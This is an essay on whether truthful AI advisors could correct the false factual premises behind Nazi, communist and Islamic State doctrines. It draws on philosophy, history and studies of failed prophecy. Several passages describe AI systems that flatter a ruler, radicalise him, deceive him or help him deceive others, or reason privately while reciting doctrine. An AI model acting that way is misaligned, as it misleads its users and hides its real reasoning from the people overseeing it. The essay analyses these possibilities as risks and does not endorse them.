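# Could truthful AI advisors correct the false beliefs behind fanatical ideologies?

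## Why might an honest AI change a fanatical ruler's mind?

Fanatical ideologies make claims about the world as well as moral demands, and many of those claims are false. The Nazi theory of race had no support in biology, and Stalin's secret police hunted conspirators who did not exist. An AI that reliably tells the truth might therefore be able to talk a fanatic out of his cause, which would matter most if he governed a country.

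Suppose a ruler persecutes a minority because he believes its members are plotting against the nation. He owns an AI system that weighs evidence far better than his officials do, and he asks it whether the plot exists. The AI examines the police files, bank records and intercepted letters, finds no plot, and tells him so.

The ruler's order to kill a minority needs two premises. The first, "The minority is plotting against the nation," is a factual premise, meaning a claim about how the world is, was or will be on which the doctrine's demands depend. The second, "Those who plot against the nation deserve to die," is a value premise, meaning a claim about what is good, deserved or required, which no fact alone can refute. The order follows only from both together, so if the ruler gives up the factual premise, he can keep all his values and still find that they no longer justify killing these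 people.

### Fanaticism, sadism and a dispute about the word

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (February 2026), David Althaus and his co-authors define a fanatic by three traits: absolute certainty about both facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. As examples of certainty, they cite Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, who declared that the Führer is always right, and a Khmer Rouge slogan that the organisation could not make mistakes. By their count, fanatical actors caused about 174 million deaths in large-scale mass violence since 1800, or 69% of the total, though they note that they are not historians and are unsure about many of the classifications.

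All three traits come in degrees. Althaus and his co-authors imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi beliefs as probabilities and so would remain open to changing his mind. He would be the ideal person for a truthful AI to advise, but he is not a full fanatic by their definition, which includes resistance to correction. Whether such an AI could change real rulers' minds therefore depends a good deal on how far short of total certainty they fall.

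Sadism is the enjoyment of other people's suffering for its own sake. A sadist in power might talk about the same plot as a fanatic, but he would want to harm people even if he stopped believing in it. This suggests that the truth could change what a fanatic wants but not what a sadist wants. Althaus and his co-authors draw the distinction less sharply. They observe that the leaders of fanatical movements, including Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot, almost always showed strongly elevated "dark" traits, such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. One ruler can have both motives, and people who hear him talk about the plot may not be able to tell which is driving him. The co-authors also note that many people with dark traits seem to know they have them and wish they were different, whereas fanatics seem more likely to stand by their desire to harm. This is an impression without figures to support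 it, but it is a reason not to assume that fanatics are easier to change.

Some commenters on the essay objected that it does not apply the word "fanatical" to liberal ideologies. One of them, an Indonesian doctoral student in sociology, cited Indonesia's anti-communist purge of 1965–66, in which between 500,000 and a million people died while Western powers encouraged the purge and provided intelligence support. One of the essay's authors replied that a fanatical anti-communism largely drove those killings, and that liberal democracies commit atrocities by violating their own safeguards, usually in secret, while concentrating all power in one party is a core feature of Marxism-Leninism. Another reader found this reply a little too convenient, since communists can also condemn communist crimes in communist terms, and few people excuse communism for that reason.

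The objection has some force against the essay's ranking of ideologies, but less against the definition, which describes how someone holds a doctrine, whatever its content. An elected president who is certain that every trade union hides a communist conspiracy, and who will do anything to stop it, fits the three traits as well as a party secretary does. An AI could check his factual premise too.

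### What sort of AI is in question

The AI systems that people now consult for advice are mostly language models, programs that developers train on trillions of words to predict how a text continues. This first stage, pre-training, gives a model its general knowledge, including knowledge of Nazi race theory and its refutations. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, or on people's ratings of its answers, until it behaves as they want. Whoever runs the finished model can also begin each conversation with a system prompt, a set of written instructions about how to answer that the user often does not see. A ruler who controls all of this can easily change what his advisor tells him, because an official can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. Retraining is slower and takes skilled people.

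*Truthful AI* (Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lukas Finnveden and colleagues, 2021) counts an AI as truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods and as honest if it states only what it believes. Outsiders can test truthfulness by comparing an AI's statements with the world, but to test honesty they would have to know what the AI believes, which nobody can yet read directly from the system. If the ruler's police have forged letters between the supposed plotters and an honest AI cannot detect the forgery, it may report in good faith that the plot exists. Neither standard requires an advisor to volunteer anything, so an AI that never states a falsehood can still keep quiet about the minority until somebody asks.

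Honesty is also separate from intent alignment, an AI's tendency to try to do what its user or owner wants. Althaus and his co-authors remark that "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia". An intent-aligned AI can easily be honest with an owner who wants the truth, but if he wants support for his doctrine, it has a reason to deceive him, or at least to help him deceive everyone else.

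### The hopeful argument, step by step

Put in order, the case for optimism runs like this:

1. The doctrine depends on false claims about the world.
2. The AI can show that those claims are false.
3. The ruler listens to the AI.
4. He accepts the correction.
5. His aims change along with his beliefs.

Any of the five steps can fail even if the others hold. If each had an 80% chance of success, given success in the steps before it, the whole argument would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is illustrative, and an advisor can try more than once. Repetition might help with a ruler who scoffs at first but later becomes worried, but it won't help if the doctrine never depended on the false claim.

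The claim may also be partly true. Persecuted people sometimes take up arms, and if forty members of the minority have formed an armed cell, a truthful AI has to say so. The ruler is then wrong only in generalizing from those forty people to the whole minority. That error is harder to correct than a belief with no basis, because every true report about the forty will feel to him like confirmation.

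Showing that a claim is false can be difficult even for a very capable system. A lack of evidence doesn't rule out a well-hidden plot, so a believer can always reply that the conspirators are careful. Fanatical states also corrupt their own evidence. During the Great Purge, Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to fictitious treason. An AI with access to those archives would have found an enormous number of confessions, though it might have noticed that they contradicted one another or that prisoners changed their stories after a few nights in the cells. It would then have had to persuade Stalin that his own police had manufactured the evidence, and accepting that would have required more of him than giving up a single false belief.

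Next, the ruler has to listen. He must at least ask the AI whether the plot is real, and leave it running after an unwelcome answer. A ruler who is certain of the plot may see no reason to ask.

A fanatical ruler's certainty matters most when he has to decide whether to accept the AI's correction. Althaus and his co-authors describe the fanatic as someone who sees doubt as evil as well as mistaken, so he can take the AI's answer as a sign that the enemy has tampered with the AI. He will fill in the details through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one already wants. Althaus and his co-authors also cite some hopeful evidence from an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even among strong believers. Still, a ruler who has signed death warrants has much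 more to lose by admitting a mistake than a participant in an experiment does.

Even if the ruler accepts the correction, his aims may not change, because the false belief may never have motivated him. A commenter on the essay compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample as many people without him. His main example was the Mongol conquests, whose leaders, he argued, wanted an empire and did not think their enemies evil. If so, an advisor would have had no false belief about an enemy to correct. One of the essay's authors replied that ideology at least contributed to many of the worst recent atrocities, and that the Holocaust, the Great Purge and the Cultural Revolution would plausibly not have happened without it. The commenter had already blamed ideology for the Great Purge, which he called useless and self-destructive. Both can be right about different rulers. If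 persecution gives a ruler land, or frightened and obedient ministers, he can stop claiming there is a plot and quickly find another justification.

### People who do not want to be corrected

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, doubts that some people would let an AI question their beliefs at all. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast in July 2023, he argued against the view that all will be well once AI systems do what humans want. Some people, he said, will have a religion and will want "an AI to help me promote that religion, not to help me question it". He also considered an AI that does what its user would ask for if the user knew everything the AI knows, which is a version of what philosophers call preference idealisation. He thinks this would not make things safe either, and he borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's question of whether AI will make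 us "wiser or more powerfully insane". Althaus quotes the passage at length beneath his own earlier post, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*.

Karnofsky gave this opinion in an interview, where he did not estimate how many people have such a wish or how many could get the AI they wanted. The motive he describes is easy to believe. He also places the failure earlier than most discussions of persuasion do, at the point where someone decides what kind of AI to build or buy.

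Someone who is absolutely certain of his doctrine, though, has no obvious reason to fear a truthful AI, since he expects it to agree with him. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that some fanatics might accept a neutral process of learning if told that more knowledge can only vindicate a person who is right. They are not very hopeful, given how skilled fanatics are at fitting contrary evidence into what they already believe. But a ruler could install a truthful advisor out of confidence and discover its view of the plot only later, when he would still control the system prompt.

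The ruler could therefore end up with any of several kinds of advisor. Althaus and his co-authors place AI systems on a scale from complete obedience to full independence, with advisors somewhere in between, and describe three ways an advisor could turn out. It could seek the truth and try to steer even a fanatical user towards more sensible views. It could be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. Or it could encourage harmful and false views, perhaps because somebody designed it to, and make the user more radical. If the ruler asked about the plot, a truth-seeking advisor would tell him that there isn't one, a sycophantic advisor would praise him for suspecting it, and a radicalising advisor would tell him that the minority across the river is also involved.

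AI models can become sycophantic through ordinary commercial training, without a ruler ordering it. Developers often fine-tune models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to reward answers that agree with them. Making a doctrine-affirming AI, one built or instructed to support an ideology's claims whatever the evidence, takes more deliberate effort, though Althaus and his co-authors note that DeepSeek's models already censor topics in line with Chinese Communist Party propaganda.

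Fanatics who insist that their AIs share their worldview could lose out to rivals whose AIs aim at the truth, the same authors argue. They blame the failure of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme partly on its rejection of relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". But the Soviet Union, also committed to an official doctrine, did build nuclear weapons. Such regimes have often let their engineers reason from evidence about rockets and reactors while leaving the doctrine untouched everywhere else. The authors suspect that AI systems could learn to do the same, reasoning empirically out of sight and reciting the doctrine to the user. The ruler could then have accurate missiles without giving up his false beliefs.

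## Which parts of fanatical doctrines are false claims about the world?

An honest advisor can correct a factual premise only if evidence bears on it. Nazi racial antisemitism, revolutionary communism and Islamic State's teaching about the end of the world all contain some claims that a scientist or an auditor could check and others that nobody can.

### Three doctrines taken apart

Hitler set out his racial theory in *Mein Kampf* (1925). He claimed that races differ in worth and that mixing them makes civilisations decay. He wrote that Jews were a race, not a religious community, and lived as parasites on other peoples. In a speech to the Reichstag on 30 January 1939, he warned that if Jewish financiers started another world war, the result would be the annihilation of the Jewish race in Europe. That threat assumes a conspiracy in which Jews acted together and had the power to start a war.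 It also depends on the value premise that a nation may kill an entire people, children included, to protect itself.

The claim about race also shaped what the Nazis demanded. Christian persecutors had often accepted Jews who converted, but the Nazis held that the supposed evil was hereditary, so baptism could not remove it. They murdered Catholics of Jewish descent, including the nun Edith Stein.

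Communists promised abundance. In his *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), Karl Marx said that communist society would distribute goods according to need in a later phase, once production had grown enough. He gave no date. In 1920 Lenin told a congress of the Communist youth league that people who were then fifteen would live to see a communist society. The Soviet Communist Party's 1961 programme said that the country would overtake the United States in output per head by 1970 and would have largely built communism by 1980. The value premise is that a party may sacrifice people living now for those who come later. When grain or machinery ran short, officials added a claim about enemies, blaming "kulaks" (better-off peasants) and saboteurs.

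Islamic State, the jihadist group that declared a caliphate in Iraq and Syria in 2014, relied on hadiths, reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words. One places a great battle between Muslims and "Romans" near Dabiq, a small town in northern Syria, shortly before the end of the world. Jason Roche (2021), in *"Crusaders" and the Islamic State Apocalypse*, quotes the first issue of the group's English-language magazine, also called *Dabiq*, in which the editors told readers that the battle would lead to the conquest of Constantinople and then Rome. In the fourth issue they printed another hadith, in which the Romans arrive under eighty banners with twelve thousand people under each, or 960,000 in all. Roche shows how the editors used the word "crusaders" to identify modern Western forces with the enemy in the prophecy. A recruit therefore had to believe that the hadith was true and that it described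 the war he saw on television. He also had to accept the value premise that a believer must fight on God's side, by whatever means the group's leaders ordered.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds that fanatics of all three kinds expect their victory to bring a utopia, and think stakes this high justify any means. A false belief about the future can therefore make cruelty seem justified where a false belief about the enemy alone would not.

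| Doctrine | Factual premise | How someone could test it | What falls if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazism | Jews are a biological race with harmful inherited traits | Study heredity, and compare people of the same descent in different circumstances | Bans on intermarriage, and the refusal to accept converts |
| Nazism | Jews secretly direct finance and Bolshevism against Germany | Trace who took particular decisions, and why | Killing as self-defence |
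| Nazism | Struggle between races is the law of history | No agreed test | Endless war for territory |
| Communism | Saboteurs cause the shortages | Audit farms and factories | Arrests of engineers and peasants |
| Communism | The Soviet Union will have built communism by 1980 | Wait, and compare output and living standards with the promise | Sacrifices that the promise justified |
| Communism | History leads to communism in the end | No agreed test | The party's right to rule without elections |
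| Islamic State | The present war is the one in the Dabiq prophecy | Check the conditions that the texts name | The call to come to Syria at once |
| Islamic State | The Last Hour will come, at a time only God knows | None while the world lasts | Readiness for the final battle |
| Islamic State | God commands this war | No observation would settle it | The duty to fight |

### How exposed each kind of claim is to evidence

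Biological claims are among the easiest to disprove. Researchers can test them at any time and in any country, although a government can shield a false one for decades, as the Soviet government did with Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity. Geneticists find far more variation within human populations than between them, and no inherited trait makes a person an enemy of Germany. An advisor in the 1930s could have challenged Nazi claims about race without genetics, by pointing to the November 1935 decree that defined who was a Jew. The decree classified people by their number of Jewish grandparents, and it counted a grandparent as Jewish if he or she had belonged to the Jewish religious community. The officials who wrote it used religious records because they had no biological test for the race they were defining.

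A conspiracy claim is easier to test when it is specific. In October 1916, after complaints that Jews were avoiding the front, the Prussian War Ministry ordered a count of Jewish soldiers. The accusation was precise enough for a count to test it, but the ministry did not publish the result during the war, and antisemites took its silence as confirmation. About 12,000 Jewish soldiers died for Germany in the war. No such count could test the broader claim that Jews secretly direct events, and people kept believing it after its best-known document, the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, was exposed as a forgery. An advisor would do better to ask a ruler which bank, meeting and order he has in mind than to argue about whether secret plots exist.

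A prediction with a date is easy to test, but only once the date arrives. In 1961 an economist could have told the Soviet leadership that its plan for 1980 was improbable, and a capable AI could have estimated how improbable. By 1981 anyone could see that the plan had failed. But governments impose sacrifices for such a plan before the date, when a believer can still dismiss the advisor's forecast as pessimism.

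The passage of time cannot disprove a prediction that has no date. According to *Jihad after the Fall of IS* (2023), the Quran teaches that no human being, not even the Prophet, can know when the Hour, the end of the world, will come. Muslim tradition does list signs of its approach, but they include natural disasters and Arabs competing to put up magnificent buildings, which a believer can find in almost any year's news. Believers can also interpret the prophesied figures in different ways. The twentieth-century Turkish thinker Said Nursi suggested that the Dajjal, the Antichrist of Islamic tradition, might be communism or atheism, while some of his students suspected Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of secular Turkey. An honest advisor can reply that earthquakes happen in every century, which may make the end seem less urgent but gives believers no reason to stop expecting it.

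An advisor can say even less about claims concerning God's will or the direction of history. If history is bound to end in communism, a defeat is only a temporary setback, and no particular event has to happen by any particular time. If God has commanded a war, losing it may mean that He is testing the faithful. An advisor can say that it knows of no good evidence for such a claim, or that equally sincere believers report receiving opposite commands. But it cannot show that the claim is false, so it would be overstating what it knows if it told a ruler flatly that God had not spoken.

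A truthful AI may have the best chance of correcting a false belief when the doctrine's own standards count against it. Scholars of hadith, for example, grade reports about Muhammad as authentic or weak, and a believer who accepts the grading has to drop a text that fails it. The AI could discuss this with him without first settling whether God exists.

### How doctrines absorb a failed prediction

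Believers can protect a prediction by removing its date or pushing it back. In the 1970s Soviet leaders announced that the country had reached "developed socialism", a long stage on the way to communism, and in 1986 the party adopted a revised programme without the old deadlines. In August 1958, at the start of the Great Leap Forward, the Chinese party's Central Committee resolved that communism in China was no longer a remote prospect. In 1987, after a famine that killed tens of millions of people and after Mao's death, a party congress placed China in the "primary stage of socialism", which it expected to last at least a hundred years.

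In *The Failure of Prophecy and the Future of IS*, the sociologist Lorne Dawson (2017) lists other ways religious groups explain a failed prophecy. Leaders can call the failure a test of faith, or blame human error or other people. They can also "spiritualise" the prophecy by saying that the event did happen, but in a spiritual realm where nobody could see it.

Islamic State's handling of Dabiq shows a group in the process of postponing a prophecy. William McCants, who wrote a book on the group's apocalyptic beliefs, describes it in Jihadica's *Apocalypse Delayed* (2016). The group made little of the prophecy about the town until 2014, when it was taking territory in northern Syria. It then named its magazine Dabiq, captured the town a few weeks later and dared its enemies to come. When the United States and its allies began bombing, one follower on Twitter calculated that only thirty more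 states had to join to reach the eighty in the prophecy. In November 2014 the group's executioner beheaded the American aid worker Peter Kassig at Dabiq and said he was waiting for the rest of the American armies.

By the spring of 2015, with the group under heavy bombing, the magazine's editors were suggesting that the battle might come later, and that a different prophecy, about a truce with the Romans, might apply first. In May, the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, still told followers that the final battles had arrived. The magazine stopped in July 2016, and in September the group launched a new one called *Rumiyah*, the Arabic name for Rome, a city it had never held. The Carter Center, an American peace organisation, treats the change of title as part of the reinterpretation, since the group could see that it might lose Dabiq.

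Turkish-backed rebels took Dabiq on 16 October 2016 after a few hours' fighting. Followers had already begun explaining that this could not be the real battle because the Mahdi, a messianic figure, had not appeared to lead the Muslims, and the eighty nations had not come. The group's newsletter, *al-Naba*, said the great battle would still happen, but only after other prophecies had come true. McCants observes that the group had not mentioned those other prophecies when it was promoting Dabiq.

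The prophecy's conditions were no closer to being met in 2014 than in 2016, so when the recruiting began, a truthful advisor could have pointed out that they were unmet. It could also have raised a problem that McCants describes in a passage quoted in Zenpundit's *My latest for Lapido*. In the prophecy, Muslims fight Romans and then conquer Constantinople, but Muslims already hold that city, and the Turks who hold it were helping the supposed Romans against Islamic State.

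In November 2017 *al-Naba* published an article telling Muslims not to apply texts about the end times without clear proof from Islamic law. Kyle Orton (2017) translated it in *The Islamic State Urges Caution About Beliefs in the Apocalypse*. The article's writers retracted no prophecy. They insisted that Muslims must believe every authentic report about the end times, including those they cannot understand, and warned that many of the reports in circulation were weak or invented. Much of what the Islamic State had published about Dabiq three years earlier would have broken this rule, but the writers did not mention that.

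Dawson saw no loss of credibility among the group's supporters after the town fell. This is weak evidence, because he cites no measure of credibility and Islamic State was also losing a war at the time. A follower who drifted away in 2017 might have lost faith in the prophecy, or might have left because the caliphate was losing its cities. *Jihad after the Fall of IS* draws on interviews with eleven people in or close to the jihadist scene in Gothenburg, and suggests that its members have begun to fit the apocalyptic story to the defeat. Because the sample is small and the researcher recruited it through his own contacts and those of the interviewees, it can show that this happens but not how often.

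It is unclear whether the group's leaders believed any of it. McCants says they may have used the prophecy cynically, or may have sincerely reinterpreted it as events changed, as other apocalyptic groups do. He thinks only senior defectors or internal documents could settle the question. An advisor might have changed the minds of sincere leaders, but it would have had nothing new to tell cynical ones.

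### "When Prophecy Fails" and the archives

Much of the expectation that believers will cling to a failed prophecy comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. The messages said that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the believers beforehand. The researchers and their paid observers joined the group covertly. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning, Martin announced a new message saying that God had called off the disaster because her group had spread so much light.

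The psychologists reported that the group, which had shunned publicity, then began eagerly seeking converts. They attributed this to what Festinger called cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with what one knows. In their theory, people who have given up a lot for a belief, and who have fellow believers around them, ease this discomfort by defending the belief harder and winning others over to it. The theory suggests that a truthful advisor's correction might leave a fanatical ruler more committed than before.

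Thomas Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) challenges nearly all of this with material from Festinger's papers, some of it newly unsealed. It shows that the group was recruiting well before December. The psychologists had written that apparently none of the fifty-odd editors and publishers who received the group's first announcement printed it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*. Martin's alien messages had been telling her since April to spread the word. The researchers also treated similar events differently. When Martin spent over an hour in early December explaining her beliefs to a cemetery-plot salesman, they included it in a period of little recruiting, but they presented her hour-and-a-half lecture to an Air Force sergeant on 18 December as a sign of new zeal.

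The researchers had also influenced the result. Group members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, and she fell into despair. He then came back and declared that all his doubts had gone. According to Festinger's own notes, she brightened at this and started writing. The message about the cancelled flood followed.

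Kelly's evidence about what later happened to the beliefs is mixed. The group dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Charles Laughead, the doctor who was her leading follower, suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly treats these remarks as abandoning the prophecy. They could equally be excuses, since Martin was revising her account of what she had expected and Laughead's remark is a clear case of the spiritualising on Dawson's list. Kelly grants that members kept up the belief for some days, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife formally recanted. His evidence about the longer term is more convincing. Martin taught new disciples for years, and the twenty-four volumes of her teachings that they compiled contain no defence of the flood prediction or of its cancellation.

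Martin never stopped believing in aliens, however. She and the Laugheads went on studying messages from space, and the Laugheads waited for another saucer in May 1955 because a different medium had told them to expect one. Kelly argues that this does not count as persistence, because the psychologists' claim was about Martin's prophecy, and the couple had believed in aliens before they met her. That is a fair criticism of the book, but the case is still discouraging for an advisor hoping to change a whole outlook, because a very public failure ended their belief in the date but not the worldview that had produced it.

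Other studies are also evidence against the idea that believers recruit harder after a prophecy fails. Kelly cites work on a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i sect and the Jehovah's Witnesses in which a failed prophecy brought no surge of recruiting and sometimes damaged morale or reduced membership. Dawson writes that the vast majority of such groups survive. Kelly replies that scholars find surviving groups more easily than dead ones, and that an influential review Dawson relies on gave five examples of survival, of which two groups broke up at once, one shrank severely and one left no verifiable trace. He also shows that an earlier review by Dawson listed a defunct Canadian group as a survivor. Kelly's argument about how many groups survive is stronger, but it concerns small religious groups and does not test the wider theory of dissonance, which psychologists have mostly studied in laboratories.

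Dawson's and Kelly's accounts do agree that it matters whether someone the believers trust quickly explains the failure. Dawson thinks that groups collapse mainly when the prophet doesn't supply an explanation. In Kelly's account, Martin recovered when the revered Brother Henry told her that he believed again. An AI that affirmed the doctrine could similarly reassure a ruler on the night his prediction failed, and give him a plausible explanation before his ministers arrived.

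A ruler's followers also find it harder to leave than Martin's did. One of Martin's followers went out during the wait to have a drink with her boyfriend and never came back. A member of Stalin's Politburo could not leave like that, so a government might keep professing a failed prediction long after most of its members had privately stopped believing it.

### Do the factual premises support the doctrine?

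Believers may hold a doctrine because of a factual premise, and would give it up without that premise, or they may cite the premise but hold the doctrine for other reasons. One clue is how much they risk on the premise. In November 1979 the followers of Juhayman al-Utaybi seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca with only about a week's worth of food because, as Orton notes, they were so confident that the end had come. Islamic State, by contrast, chose not to fight to the end at Dabiq, and The Soufan Center's *The Islamic State After Dabiq and Mosul* (2016) calls its military strategy in retreat "decidedly non-apocalyptic". Orton thinks that outsiders overrate the role of the Dabiq prophecy in the group's strategy, though he accepts that it helped to attract foreign fighters. The prophecy could therefore have been a real reason for a recruit in Britain to join, even if his commander held the doctrine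 for other reasons.

People's behavior after a premise is discredited is better evidence. The belief that communism was close had helped to justify forcing Chinese peasants into giant communes. In the early 1980s the party dismantled the communes and let families farm for themselves again, ending a policy that had caused millions of deaths. Its leaders kept their monopoly on power, which they now defended by pointing to economic growth and national strength. Evidence had much more effect on the policy than on the claim to rule, and even the policy changed only after a catastrophe and Mao's death.

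Nazi antisemitism also rested on premises other than race. Europeans had persecuted Jews for centuries without a theory of race, accusing them of killing Christ or poisoning wells, and a Nazi who stopped believing the racial biology could still have believed in a Jewish conspiracy. But the claim about descent mattered, because officials used it to decide whom to kill. When the German army occupied Crimea in 1941, two small Turkic-speaking peoples lived there, the Karaites and the Krymchaks. The Karaites followed the Hebrew Bible but rejected the Talmud, and an office in Berlin had ruled in 1939 that they did not count as Jews. The Krymchaks practised rabbinic Judaism. The Germans in Crimea consulted Berlin about both groups, then largely spared the Karaites and murdered most of the Krymchaks.

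## What would a fanatic or a sadist still want if he knew all the facts?

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a Nazi who learns from convincing documents that he and his wife are both the children of Jews. The Nazi could reply that he and his family should therefore be sent to Buchenwald. Hare called someone who would say this a fanatic. He thought hardly any Nazi would, but he could find no error in the reasoning of one who did.

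### Hare's Nazi

Hare held that anyone who says "I ought to do this to him" must be ready to act on that judgment and must accept that someone ought to do the same to him if their positions were reversed. A creditor who thinks he ought to have his debtor jailed, for example, has to accept that his own creditor ought to have him jailed. Once they know the facts and imagine themselves in the cell, most people would rather withdraw the claim than accept that.

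The fanatic stands by his judgment that Jews ought to die. He sincerely agrees that he ought to die too if he is a Jew, because he wants a world without Jews more than he wants to live. New facts about heredity or conspiracies would not change his mind either, because his desire does not depend on anything Jews have supposedly done.

Hare thought such people were rare, because most Nazis held false beliefs or had never seriously imagined themselves in their victims' place. He gave no figures, but a few people have faced something close to his test. Csanád Szegedi, a leading politician in Hungary's far-right Jobbik party, found out that his grandmother was a Jewish survivor of Auschwitz. After the news became public in 2012, he left the party and began practising Judaism. Daniel Burros, a Ku Klux Klan organiser in New York, shot himself in October 1965, hours after the *New York Times* reported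 that he was Jewish. He had always known he was Jewish, so he may have killed himself because he couldn't bear the exposure rather than because he was applying his doctrine to himself.

Hermann Göring found a third response. When people alleged that Erhard Milch, his deputy at the air ministry, had a Jewish father, Göring obtained a statement from Milch's mother that another man was the father. Milch later became a field marshal. Hare could have shown that Göring was being inconsistent, but Göring did not mind. A ruler can fail Hare's test by exempting himself and his friends, and still go on killing everyone else.

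Hare wanted to tell the Nazi afterwards that the documents were forged, and then ask whether he still thought the same about killing Jews. An honest advisor could not deceive a ruler this way. It could only ask him what he would want if such documents turned up, and it is easy to give a brave answer to a hypothetical question.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued that someone who fully grasps how strongly a victim wants to live will want just as strongly to be spared if he were ever in the victim's place. The fanatic could then keep his view only if his wish for a world without Jews were stronger than all his victims' wishes combined, and Hare doubted that anyone's was. But this argument assumes that understanding leads to sympathy. A torturer may understand his prisoner's pain very well and enjoy it for that reason. A sadist can also avoid Hare's argument by never claiming that he *ought*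 to torture anyone.

### Two rulers with perfect information

Other philosophers have asked what a person would want if he were fully informed. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by having a person picture the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". He considered a desire rational only if it survived this procedure. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his uninformed self to drink clear fluids, and Railton thinks this is what makes the fluids good for him. Railton asks what the informed self would want the uninformed self to want, because the two are in different situations and may need different things.

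Suppose two rulers persecute the same minority, one out of conviction and the other for pleasure, and both say the minority is plotting against the nation. Suppose both then learn all the facts.

The fanatic learns that there is no plot, so he loses any reason that depended on it. If he also believed that God had commanded the persecution, full information would include whether God exists and what He wants, and he would lose that reason too if he learned that there had been no such command. Philosophers can stipulate that he knows this, but an advisor cannot prove it to him. A fully informed fanatic might therefore give up much more of his doctrine than a fanatic with even the best advisor would, although Hare's Nazi would give up none of it.

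The sadist also learns that there is no plot, but this removes only his excuse, because he already knew that the prisoners were suffering. Brandt's procedure would require him to picture their suffering vividly and repeatedly, and he would probably enjoy that. Railton's account gives slightly more reason for hope, because the sadist's informed self might want his ordinary self to lose the taste for cruelty if he was losing his friends or his freedom over it. Most sadists face such losses, but a dictator can avoid many of them. Railton tied moral rightness to the interests of everyone affected, counted equally, not to whatever an informed person wants for himself.

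David Sobel questioned in 1994 whether the idea of a fully informed self makes sense. He argued that to compare two lives properly, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside, and some experiences cannot be learned from a description. If the person lived the lives one after another, memories of the first would affect how he experienced the second. If he forgot each life before starting the next, he would still have to remember them all together at the end to compare them. A ruler who had lived through his prisoners' torture might become merciful or might want revenge on everyone, and which of these happened could depend on the order of his experiences.

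Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. Someone able to take in so much information might have to be a very different person, with different sensitivities, and it is unclear why the actual person should care what that other person wants. Suppose an advisor told a ruler that he would stop the executions if he knew what the condemned know. The ruler could easily make the same objection, replying that a man who felt that way would be too weak to govern.

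In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the wider view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of him would value. This view had been his best guess, but he came to doubt that it could provide the authoritative standard people hope for. The first problem is circularity, since deciding which changes would improve a person already requires some values. The second is indeterminacy, since different ways of idealising the same person may give different answers. The third is passivity, which means treating one's values as something to find out when one may have to choose them. On the version he prefers, people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and beyond that they can choose how much authority to give a hypothetical self.

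This matters more for the fanatic than for the sadist. If Carlsmith is right, an advisor can point out a ruler's mistake about means, such as believing that arresting engineers will produce more grain, but it cannot tell him that refusing to be guided by his better-informed self is the same kind of mistake.

### How much could the truth do for a sadist?

Real people's motives are mixed, whereas the contrast between the two rulers assumes that a sadist's desire doesn't depend on any factual belief. Many cruel people believe that their victims deserve what they get, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that an ideology can let sadists indulge themselves and still think of themselves as virtuous. A guard who enjoys beating "saboteurs" might feel ashamed if he learned from an advisor that they had sabotaged nothing, and he might stop if he cares about being a decent person.

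Experiments suggest that many people with sadistic traits don't need provocation as an excuse to hurt someone. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus let participants blast an opponent with unpleasant noise. Those who scored high on sadism were willing to do a tedious task first to earn the chance to hurt an innocent opponent who would not retaliate. David Chester, Nathan DeWall and Brian Enjaian (2019) ran eight studies with 2,255 participants and found that sadism predicted aggression whether or not the target had provoked them.

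Chester and his colleagues also found that more sadistic participants felt more pleasure while they were being aggressive, but that their mood got worse afterwards. If they had expected to feel good afterwards, they were wrong about a fact, and an advisor could point this out. However, the studies tracked how participants felt, which doesn't show that they had expected otherwise. Laboratory aggression is also very mild, such as blasting a stranger with noise, so the result may not hold for a ruler who has enjoyed his power over prisoners for twenty years.

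Even a sadistic ruler who accepted that cruelty would lower his mood afterward might not change, just as people keep drinking although they know about hangovers. He could decide that the pleasure was worth the low mood, or try to cure the low mood with another victim. The pleasure in these studies also depended on the participants' belief that the other person had suffered. A lie about that might have spoiled it, but an honest advisor would have to confirm that the prisoner was in pain if the ruler asked.

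Learning the truth could take away some sadists' excuse for cruelty, and it might persuade a few that cruelty makes them unhappy. An advisor can do little with either effect, because both depend on the sadist wanting something else, such as to be just or content, more than he wants to hurt people.

### Values that people refuse to trade

A fanatic's values can be as hard to change as a sadist's pleasure in cruelty. Psychologists call a value sacred when people refuse to trade it for material goods, no matter how much they are offered. The anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Jeremy Ginges, who have studied such values in conflicts, argue that people become willing to kill and die for a cause when a sacred value fuses with their group identity.

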